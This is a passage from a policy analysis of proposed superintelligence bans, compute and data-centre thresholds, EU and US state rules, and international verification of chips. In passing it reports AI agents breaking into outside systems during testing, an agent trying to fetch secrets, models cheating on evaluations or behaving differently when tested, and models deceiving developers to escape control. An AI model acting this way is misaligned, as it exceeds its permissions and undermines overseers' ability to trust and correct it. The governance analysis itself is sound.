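However, a developer finds out for certain what a model can do only after training it, when the offence of developing it is already complete. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and developers would have reason not to look hard for abilities that would make their product illegal. Nobody can safely test directly for the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to infer it from partial evidence, such as skill at hacking or persuasion.

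A group of systems could also exceed the ban's threshold even if each system alone stays below it. A court would have to decide, for instance, whether the agents in the Hugging Face breach were one system or more than a thousand. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told CBS News that a massive cluster of AIs smarter than all of humanity together "would certainly count". A bill could easily specify that such groups count, provided its drafters anticipated the problem.

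The opposite mistake is to forbid a system that is very capable but harmless. The Senate bill would outlaw a system that outperformed people at most intellectual tasks, even if it could only answer doctors' questions and could not act by itself. Campaigners may reply, often correctly, that somebody would soon connect such a system to the internet.

### Drawing it by computing power

A limit on training compute avoids most of these problems of proof. The developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Company records, chip purchases and electricity bills would be evidence. Ten thousand leading AI chips from 2023, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

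A threshold based on operations measures how much computation went into training a model, but lawmakers care about what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a finished model use more computing power on each question. So the models that a fixed threshold allows become more dangerous every year. The threshold also covers models that were never very dangerous. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold in the Senate bill. A weather forecasting model trained with as many operations could be covered too, unless the final text exempted narrow systems.

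Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the legislation tracker Congress Docket, the bill allows a different definition if the Secretary of Energy proposes one and Congress approves it. This would help the threshold keep up with better training methods, though probably not quickly.

In S. 5493, the compute threshold determines which systems the pause covers and which need a charter afterwards, but the permanent bans do not depend on it. A crude measure does less damage in a licensing rule than in a permanent ban, because a company with a harmless model could still apply for a charter once the pause ended. But the threshold is so low that the pause would stop work on many new models weaker than those already in service.

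### Drawing it around data centres

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed six months before he introduced the superintelligence bill, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and stop new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or going ahead against the wishes of local communities. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Most of the conditions have nothing to do with superintelligence, so the moratorium could continue long after the safety problem was solved.

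A site counts as an AI data centre if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. This second test does not mention AI, so a large supercomputer for climate research could meet it. A training run on the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would draw only roughly 15 megawatts, so prosecutors would have to rely on the vaguer words "at scale" to cover it.

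Breaches would be fairly easy to prove, since a data centre is a large building with a power connection. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and send inspectors. But existing data centres could keep running, so a company could train its next model in them, more efficiently each year. The moratorium would slow the industry's growth without forbidding any particular system, and it would stop a new data centre for customer-service chatbots as well as one for the most ambitious research.

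### Drawing it by a trait: a worked example

The precursor list in S. 5493 is meant to identify dangerous systems earlier than a capability test would. The easiest way to see whether the list covers too much is to apply its first trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to models that existed in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI reported on 18 November that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

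If automating part of AI research is enough, these agents have the trait, because monitoring training runs is part of that research. But so do the simple programs that developers have used for years to try out different training settings and keep the best. If "automate" means doing the whole job, agents that fail at more than half of these tasks do not have the trait. A court would probably look for something in between, but the wording includes no percentage to guide it.

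"Greatly accelerate" is an alternative test, and the best evidence on it comes from METR, one of the organisations that OpenAI asked to review the summer's breach. Reason reports that METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. If AI accounts for more than half of the added speed, it made progress at least one and a half times as fast as before. Many people would call that a great acceleration. A defence lawyer would answer that well-specified tasks leave out the hardest parts of research, and that the speed-up also depended on Anthropic's staff and chips, since the same model used in a school would not accelerate AI research at all.

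Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed. He relies on the sponsors' own press release, which states that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The press release is not law, but Sanders and Casar would find it awkward to argue later that "automate" means something more demanding. According to Tom's Guide, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which is compatible with Schlangen's conclusion. A small chatbot that answers questions about train times may well have none of the listed traits. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models probably have the first one, so Schlangen's charge holds for the models that matter most in this dispute.

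The recklessness standard also gives some force to his charge that the bill would "criminalize" them. A company that had published a 46% completion rate could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk, while a competitor that had never measured its agents' research ability would have a better defence. The bill would therefore discourage companies from collecting and publishing the figures that a regulator needs, unless the new department required it.

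Companies could try to make their models legal by removing the forbidden trait under the department's supervision, but the capacity to do AI research would be very hard to remove. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a model that can do this for a biologist can do it for an AI developer. A company could train its model to refuse requests for AI research, but the bill forbids the capacity itself, which would still be in the weights.

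### Objections, and a narrower ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill as soon as the sponsors announced it. In the statement from ITIF (2026), the group's president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families, at a time when politicians say they care about affordability.

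Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI. He told reporters that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", and Roll Call quotes him as saying that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". A drug company, for instance, has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine, even if the medicine might save lives. The sponsors can also argue that the potential losses are too large to risk for cheaper goods. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

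This is a good reply to Castro on superintelligence, but a much weaker defence of the precursor list. If the first trait covers today's best general models, the bill would take away tools that medical researchers already use, and Casar's reassurance would be wrong. The sponsors could still defend the list's breadth by arguing that once a system clearly exceeds human performance in most domains, it may be too late to enforce anything, so the law has to apply when AI starts to speed up its own development. That is a serious argument, but it means accepting a large loss now, which the sponsors have not done openly.

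In November Casar suggested a narrower law. He posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress. Such a law could forbid an activity, such as using AI to build more powerful AI, without forbidding every model capable of it. Anthropic could keep selling a model to hospitals, for example, while the law restricted that model's use in training the next one. The law would still force the leading companies to change how they work. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes two disclosures from such companies, in a single week of September, that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself.

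The drafters would have to decide how much human involvement makes it legal to use AI to improve AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September Casar was concerned with models that improve themselves without human input. A company could get around a ban on such models by having an employee approve each step without reading it. But a ban on any use of AI that speeds up AI research would cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug.

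A workable rule would probably name specific acts, such as letting a model start a large training run or change its successor's training code before a named person has reviewed the change. Inspectors could check compliance using logs of who or what launched each run. Dario Amodei's suggestion that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor would be even simpler to verify, because inspectors would need only two dates. Legislators could also require only disclosure. One Senate bill, published on GovInfo, lists automated research towards more powerful AI among the behaviour that must be reported to a federal department.

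Each of these rules would not cover a superintelligence built mainly by human researchers. They might also delay safety work, since companies use AI to look for faults in new models. An exemption for safety research would help, but a company could then describe much of its ordinary research as safety research.

Casar thinks a pared-down bill might attract some Republican votes. When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

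## How limits work without a ban

Governments that reject a ban can still set conditions on how companies build, test and sell frontier models. The lightest condition requires a company to publish a safety plan describing which risks it checks for and what it will do about them, and to pay a fine if it doesn't follow the plan. This keeps companies from quietly dropping their promises, but since they write the plans themselves, they can stay within the law by promising little.

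Incident reports let officials warn other possible victims and fix weak rules. But they arrive after the damage, and only if the company has noticed it. OpenAI did not discover the June breach of the Medicare portal until August, so even a 24-hour reporting deadline, counted from discovery, would have left the Australian government uninformed until then.

Testing a model before release can reveal dangerous abilities. Evaluators might, for example, ask it to break into a practice network or help with steps towards a biological weapon. An outside audit examines the model and also checks whether the company's staff ran the tests they had promised, who can copy the weights, and what managers did about warnings. Tests and audits prevent harm only if somebody has the authority to act on a bad result.

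Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough, so it has a strong reason to answer officials' questions quickly. If officials only have the power to block models, a model stays in use while they gather evidence against it. The drawback of licensing is that harmless models have to wait too, and small companies may struggle with the cost of applying. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but probably not for a delayed benefit, such as a medicine that arrives a year late. A licence requirement for release doesn't restrict what the company does with the model internally, unless the law also requires permission to train or use it.

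Some rules restrict a use of AI without restricting the model itself. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Such bans work against harm that a seller or user chooses to cause, but they are much less useful against an agent that breaks into a computer without being asked to.

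Liability applies after the fact, and deters only companies that expect a victim or prosecutor to find out what they did. Since 30 September, people in Italy can face criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market. Its strictest rules for model developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group, practically the same threshold as for the pause in Bernie Sanders's bill. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.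 Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers developers must address, including biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents under Article 91 and run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

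The Commission can order a withdrawal without a court's permission, and Article 93 does not require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage first. But the order would probably take weeks or months, because officials normally begin with documents, evaluate the model if the documents leave doubts, and may then negotiate with the developer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the questions concerned safety, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. The office has few people to check the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*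 that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

The Act is less clear about models still in testing, the stage when most of the summer's incidents began. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but Article 2 exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a break-in during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

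The Act also requires something close to an off switch. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Systems count as high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. The button is for the organisation using the system and gives governments no power to turn the system off. The rule does not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these obligations. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

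### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law does not let the state order a company to withdraw a model.

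The reporting duty is also narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The summer's break-ins injured nobody, so the law might not have required a company to report them.

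New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted safeguards too, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

The fastest power the US government had over an AI model in 2026 came from export controls, which were written for other purposes. The Commerce Department used them in June to issue an order to Anthropic that took effect within hours and did not need a judge's approval.

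### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a slower procedure in which a court would decide whether to suspend a model. On 16 October Politico reported that the company had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main steps. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine developers and their frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department, and no other federal agency or official, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

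The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this list leaves out AI-powered fraud, and that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people.

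Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) points out that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion match those in SB 53. But California uses them to help define which risks a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may act. Officials who must prove a catastrophe in advance will often have to wait. The word "imminent" makes this worse for loss of control, because a model that is learning to evade its developer's controls may pose no imminent danger to 50 people until it has escaped. By then, an order to its developer may no longer stop it.

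According to Infobae, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm a suspension does to the developer, but not the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model running. He also argued that the bill would leave people less protected than they are now, because it would override state laws such as SB 53.

The bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

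Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, partly defended the draft. He called it "pretty reasonable" and thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. But he considered it weaker than that bill, which would give the government more power to make rules and halt dangerous models. In comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to weaken those powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this. Besides the June order, the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February.

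David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the opposite complaint. He warned that the draft set the threshold for a frontier model too low and could therefore cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

On 18 October Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to narrow the draft bill's section on state laws, reconsider the threshold of 50 deaths and propose safeguards against companies shopping for the most lenient auditor. He still wanted a judge to decide whether to block a model. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino described the aim as blocking models that combine "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". A court could apply that test much earlier than the one in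 the draft, because officials would have to prove only what the model can do and which safeguards it lacks, without predicting when the harm would happen or how many victims there would be.

### Britain's voluntary system

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's best-known testing bodies, tests a model only if the developer agrees, since no law requires developers to use it. Regulators also cannot stop a release they consider too dangerous, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* explains. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

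Money does not guarantee access to models. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The model had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

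By 25 September, the institute could lose new models from OpenAI and a second one from Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That same month, Dario Amodei was promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. A company can sincerely support independent testing and still want to choose the tester, which a voluntary system allows it to do.

The problem predates the tensions of 2026. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at an international summit the previous November (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

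In early September, UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. On 19 October the government proposed a more modest measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation with industry.

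Critics disagree about whether the amendment is too strong or too weak. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish refusal. If an energy company used a foreign model, she writes, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, argues in *Cyber security* that the amendment is too weak. He says the government could gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. In one near miss, an agent at his company tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems but failed, so there was no incident to investigate.

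Both critics may be right, because a law can cover many companies and still apply only after something has gone wrong. Neither describes a power to stop a model, such as the one peers had asked for.

Two parliamentary committees want much more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Alex Sobel, called for a new AI law and a single oversight body able to impose sanctions. In its more detailed report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the Commons business committee calls for a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and testing, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable and the institute would supply the technical evidence, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee insists that the safeguards apply while developers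 are still building a system, the stage at which the summer's incidents began.

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, responded to the demand for compulsory testing in early December by saying that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it made testing a legal requirement. He said that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having no regulation, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

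Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The gap is only four percentage points, even though the EU has binding rules for frontier models and Britain does not. Companies might react more strongly now that the Commission can enforce its rules, and they would give up the British market more readily than the much larger European one. Still, the figures suggest that the drawback Reynolds describes is moderate. Britain also runs some of that risk already, as it discovered with Mythos 5.1.

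### What testing can miss

All these limits work better if somebody can find out what a model can do. Testing is good at proving that a dangerous ability exists, for example when a model breaks into a practice network. Evaluators learn much less when the model fails, because it might succeed with a better prompt.

Models also break the rules of tests. The AI Security Institute calls it "cheating" when a model goes beyond its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Its research suggests more capable models could cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). An evaluator who misses the cheating may give the model a misleading score, and a regulator may then license the model.

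Testing can itself cause harm. During testing, Anthropic's models were able to reach three organisations' systems because the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about internet access. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that such failures come from poor configuration and monitoring. He recommends knowing which passwords and network connections an agent can use, and being able to revoke them one at a time.

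This supports the case for limits, since a regulator can require secure test environments without banning anything. It also shows that limits depend heavily on companies following the rules competently. The developers with the most experience of testing frontier models made these mistakes, and a smaller company with fewer security staff would probably make more.

Some companies have also been slow to meet simple legal duties. In August the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data, as the AI Act requires, nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Some may not have had to publish a summary yet, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to make older models comply. But a summary of training data is easier to produce than a convincing case that a model is safe.

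### Tightening limits in stages

Supporters of limits can accept much of this criticism and reply that governments don't have to get the rules right the first time. Governments can begin with disclosure, learn from the reports, and add audits, licences or a power to suspend models as the danger grows. Each step costs less than a ban and can be reversed if the fears prove exaggerated. Amodei's principles for legislation, published in November, would fit this sequence. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development.

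Governments can move quickly when an incident frightens them. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) records that British ministers said on 12 October they would explore strengthening the cybersecurity bill against AI risks. They had an amendment ready a week later. But Labour still has not kept its manifesto promise of binding rules for the leading developers.

Limits can also loosen in stages. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, including the stop button requirement, six days before they were due to apply. Anthropic's draft would have replaced some state rules with federal ones that several safety advocates considered weaker.

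Gradual tightening works best against dangers that grow slowly and give warning. The break-ins of 2026 were warnings of this kind, serious enough to alarm legislators but small enough to recover from. Gradual tightening does not protect against the irreversible first mistake that campaigners fear, but legislators could reduce that risk by writing the later, stricter limits into law in advance. For example, the law could require a developer to get a licence before training its next model once its agents can complete a certain share of its research tasks without help. Parliament or Congress would then not have to agree on a new law during an emergency. But the developer would have a reason to make its agents look less capable than they are, so someone else would have to test them.

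## How a ban or limits could hold across borders

British ministers refused a shutdown power in September partly because blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. The Medicare breach supports that reasoning, since OpenAI ran the agent that got into the Australian portal, and an Australian ban on using such agents would probably not have kept it out. But the breach also shows that a country can suffer damage from models it doesn't host, which gives it a strong interest in what other governments allow.

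### What one country can do alone

A national ban can stop companies from training frontier models within the country and keep its hospitals and banks from relying on them. A government can also set terms for selling to its market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants small states to be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer that disliked the condition could do without its market, but would find the EU's much harder to give up.

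Neither a national ban nor national limits would stop a developer from moving abroad. Researchers can move within months, and a company can copy a model's weights to another country in hours. Data centres are much harder to replace, because a new site needs a very large power supply and thousands of chips. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China 15%. A British ban would therefore drive away researchers but few of the largest training runs, because most of those already happen elsewhere.

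Companies leaving the United States would have to rebuild most of the world's computing capacity abroad, using chips whose export the US government controls. US orders also reach customers worldwide, and one in June affected Anthropic's foreign users. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called that order "strictly nationalist" and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switch off access like a light, according to the Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

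So the ministers' objection is strong for Britain and much weaker for the United States, where it applies mainly because of China. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would have time to catch up.

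### An off switch for the whole world

The most developed proposal for stopping both countries comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt AI development on demand. Using it would begin a worldwide halt, lasting until researchers had good reason to believe progress could resume without a catastrophe.

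Barnett and Scher accept that governments don't yet agree on the need for a halt. They think it should be uncontroversial to build the means to halt AI now, since people who doubt that AI will escape control may still want to be able to stop terrorists from using it. They compare their plan with light regulation, a US government project to build advanced AI first, and mutual threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only under their own plan. They admit it would be difficult to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

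The off switch itself is controversial because a body that can see and stop all large AI projects could use that power to hold back one country's industry. A government that expects to win the AI race also has little reason to create such a body. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, concede that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. They reply that controlling dangerous models once the models have spread would take far more intrusive measures, and might be impossible.

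The halt could also last decades, which is how long Barnett and Scher think researchers might need to reach the required confidence. In November Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

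### Which measures are ready

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that a halt might need and grade how ready the technology for each was in 2025. By my count of their grades, 15 faced no technical hurdle, 12 needed significant effort and 8 had no working prototype.

| Purpose | No technical hurdle | Significant effort needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting and monitoring data centres | Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
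| Limiting chip production | Spotting new factories; closing factories in a way others can verify | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain built-in controls |
| Controlling how people use chips | Setting compute thresholds; monitoring or restricting whole data centres | Setting capability thresholds; choosing which data centres to monitor; chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls in chips or software; monitoring personal computers |
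| Watching developers | Capability reports; outside evaluations; whistleblowers; espionage | Safety inspections; resident auditors | Automated auditors |
| Keeping models from spreading | Limiting who can use a model; restricting open-weight releases | Protecting weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware, or that nobody can retrain |
| Limiting research | Tracking key researchers; telling models not to help with AI research | Banning lines of research; monitoring researchers' computers | None listed |

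The measures in the first column mostly depend on people, such as inspectors, informants and clerks who keep records. They face "no technical hurdle", so governments could start them now, but they may not yet be in use. The public might also not accept them. Tracking researchers, for example, is technically easy but would seriously intrude on their freedom.

The measures in the last column would let hardware or software do more of the checking, and most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues assess rely on some of them. There has been some progress since they assigned their grades. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. But customers would choose whether to install it, so it would not expose a government that wanted to hide its chips.

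### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Verification would start at the few dozen plants that make the chips needed for advanced AI. These plants depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could compare each plant's production records with what buyers say they received. Chips sold before inspections began would be the hardest to account for, especially any that smugglers have since moved.

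Each country would declare its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check serial numbers against the declaration, and leave tamper-resistant cameras to show whether anyone removed hardware between visits. Governments would find it easier to agree to this if the chips were in a few registered sites, because inspectors would have less reason to enter other buildings.

Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while copies of a finished model can answer customers mostly independently. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, leaving each group able to serve customers but poorly suited to a large joint training run. They could also measure power use and network traffic from outside the machines, without reading a company's data.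 But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks, which can look like ordinary use from outside.

Finally, governments would have to look for secret sites, using satellite images, electricity records, spies and whistleblowers. The largest sites are impossible to hide. The research group Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That could run about 63 times as many 2023 chips as the ten thousand in the earlier example, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Senate bill, in about 11 hours.

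Smaller sites are a bigger problem. If 2% of the chips at a site that size disappeared, whoever had them could reach the same threshold in less than a month, in a building that used about 19 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. The resulting model would be well behind the 2026 frontier, so a small error in the chip count would be tolerable at first.

### Why verification gets harder

Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, the chips sold in the next nine months will have about as much computing power as all the chips sold before them, so every nine months of delay would roughly double the computing power that inspectors have to account for.

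This is a good argument for stopping chip production early, which Barnett and colleagues consider as a separate plan. Rival states could check fairly easily that production had stopped, because advanced chip factories are large, fragile and expensive, and a closed one stops using electricity. Barnett and colleagues believe an early moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips. But it would be very expensive, since some of the same factories make processors for phones and computers. Governments would have to close those production lines too, or let inspectors check which designs the factories were making.

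Every method based on counting chips becomes weaker as training needs fewer of them. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 of the same chips in four years. Those chips would use roughly 2.4 megawatts, little enough that a government could hide them in an ordinary office complex.

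A halt would probably slow this improvement, because researchers need chips for their experiments and would lose the help of the newest models. Barnett and colleagues therefore also consider banning some research, even though ideas are much harder for inspectors to detect than data centres. Strict limits on chips could delay advanced AI by years, but they would have to become stricter over time to keep working.

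### Who would join, and who would cheat

A government's willingness to join an agreement depends on whether it thinks the first superintelligence could be controlled. A country that cheated might gain a decisive military advantage if the system obeyed its makers, but would be among the victims if nobody could control it. Hunt's argument about military powers losing control of their weapons depends on the system being uncontrollable, so it is persuasive only to leaders who share his view of the danger. A leader who was unsure might still rather take the risk at home than let a rival take it.

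Smaller countries have less to lose by joining an agreement, because few of them could win the race. They also face the risks of models that other countries build. Their support would make the agreement more legitimate, and some of them control important suppliers, as the Netherlands does with ASML. But they can't make up for the absence of the United States or China.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain both countries that requires little trust between them. The paper argues that any state close to dominating the others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project. Rivals could begin with espionage and cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, in the extreme case, could bomb data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks,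 Schmidt and Wang think fear of sabotage would discourage states from racing, and they would add export controls and better security to keep the technology from terrorists.

Barnett and Scher doubt that such threats would be stable, and they rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. Each country would have to be able to see what its rivals were building and damage it. That is plausible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but it may not remain so. Developers' security would also have to keep out terrorists while still letting in foreign spies.

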